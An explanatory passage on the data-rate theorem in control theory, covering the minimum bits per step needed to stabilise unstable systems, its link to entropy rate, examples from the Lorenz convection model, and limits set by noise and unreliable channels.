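Control theorists have worked out how much information this takes. Suppose that a quantity x is multiplied by λ at every step, with λ greater than 1, and that a controller can add a push u:

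x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t).

1. The controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w.
2. One step later, the interval is λw wide.
3. A sensor sends a message of R bits, which can pick out one of 2^R equal pieces. The width falls to λw/2^R.
4. The controller pushes the middle of that piece to zero, and the cycle repeats.

The interval shrinks only if 2^R is greater than λ, so the controller needs more than log₂ λ bits per step. If x doubles every step, the controller needs more than 1 bit. No controller can shrink the interval with fewer bits, because R bits allow only 2^R different responses, which would be too few to cover the spread.

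The data-rate theorem extends this to systems with many variables. Disturbances grow in some directions, and the growth factor per step in each is the size of an unstable eigenvalue. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum data rate for a noise-free linear system as the sum of log₂ of these sizes. The rate therefore depends only on their product, as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) also states. Directions in which disturbances die out add nothing to the minimum rate.

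For a linear system, this sum is also the rate at which the system produces new information, the counterpart of the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy of a chaotic system. It is therefore both the floor on a passive forecaster's loss and the amount of information a controller needs to remove the uncertainty.

In a nonlinear system, the minimum information rate needed for control depends on the state being held. Near a steady state, the theorem applies to the equations linearised around that state. Lorenz's 1963 convection model has an entropy rate of 1.3 bits per time unit when left alone. Disturbances grow slowly around either of its two steady circulating states, so holding the fluid in one would take at least about 0.27 bits per time unit. Holding the fluid motionless would take at least about 17 bits per time unit, because disturbances there grow much faster. These two minimums assume that the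 system is already near the target state and that the controller can push it in the direction needed.

Random disturbances leave some uncertainty however much the controller measures. If each step adds a random amount spread over a range of width W, then with λ = 2 and 2 bits per step, the controller can keep x within W of its target. With 3 bits it can keep x within 0.67W. Even unlimited bits would only bring this down to 0.5W, because the controller can't respond to a disturbance before it happens.

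Errors in the messages make control even harder. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over many ordinary noisy channels, the chance of a large excursion falls no faster than a power of its size, so extreme excursions are much more common than under a normal distribution. The controller therefore needs enough bits on average and also messages that become more reliable the longer it waits.
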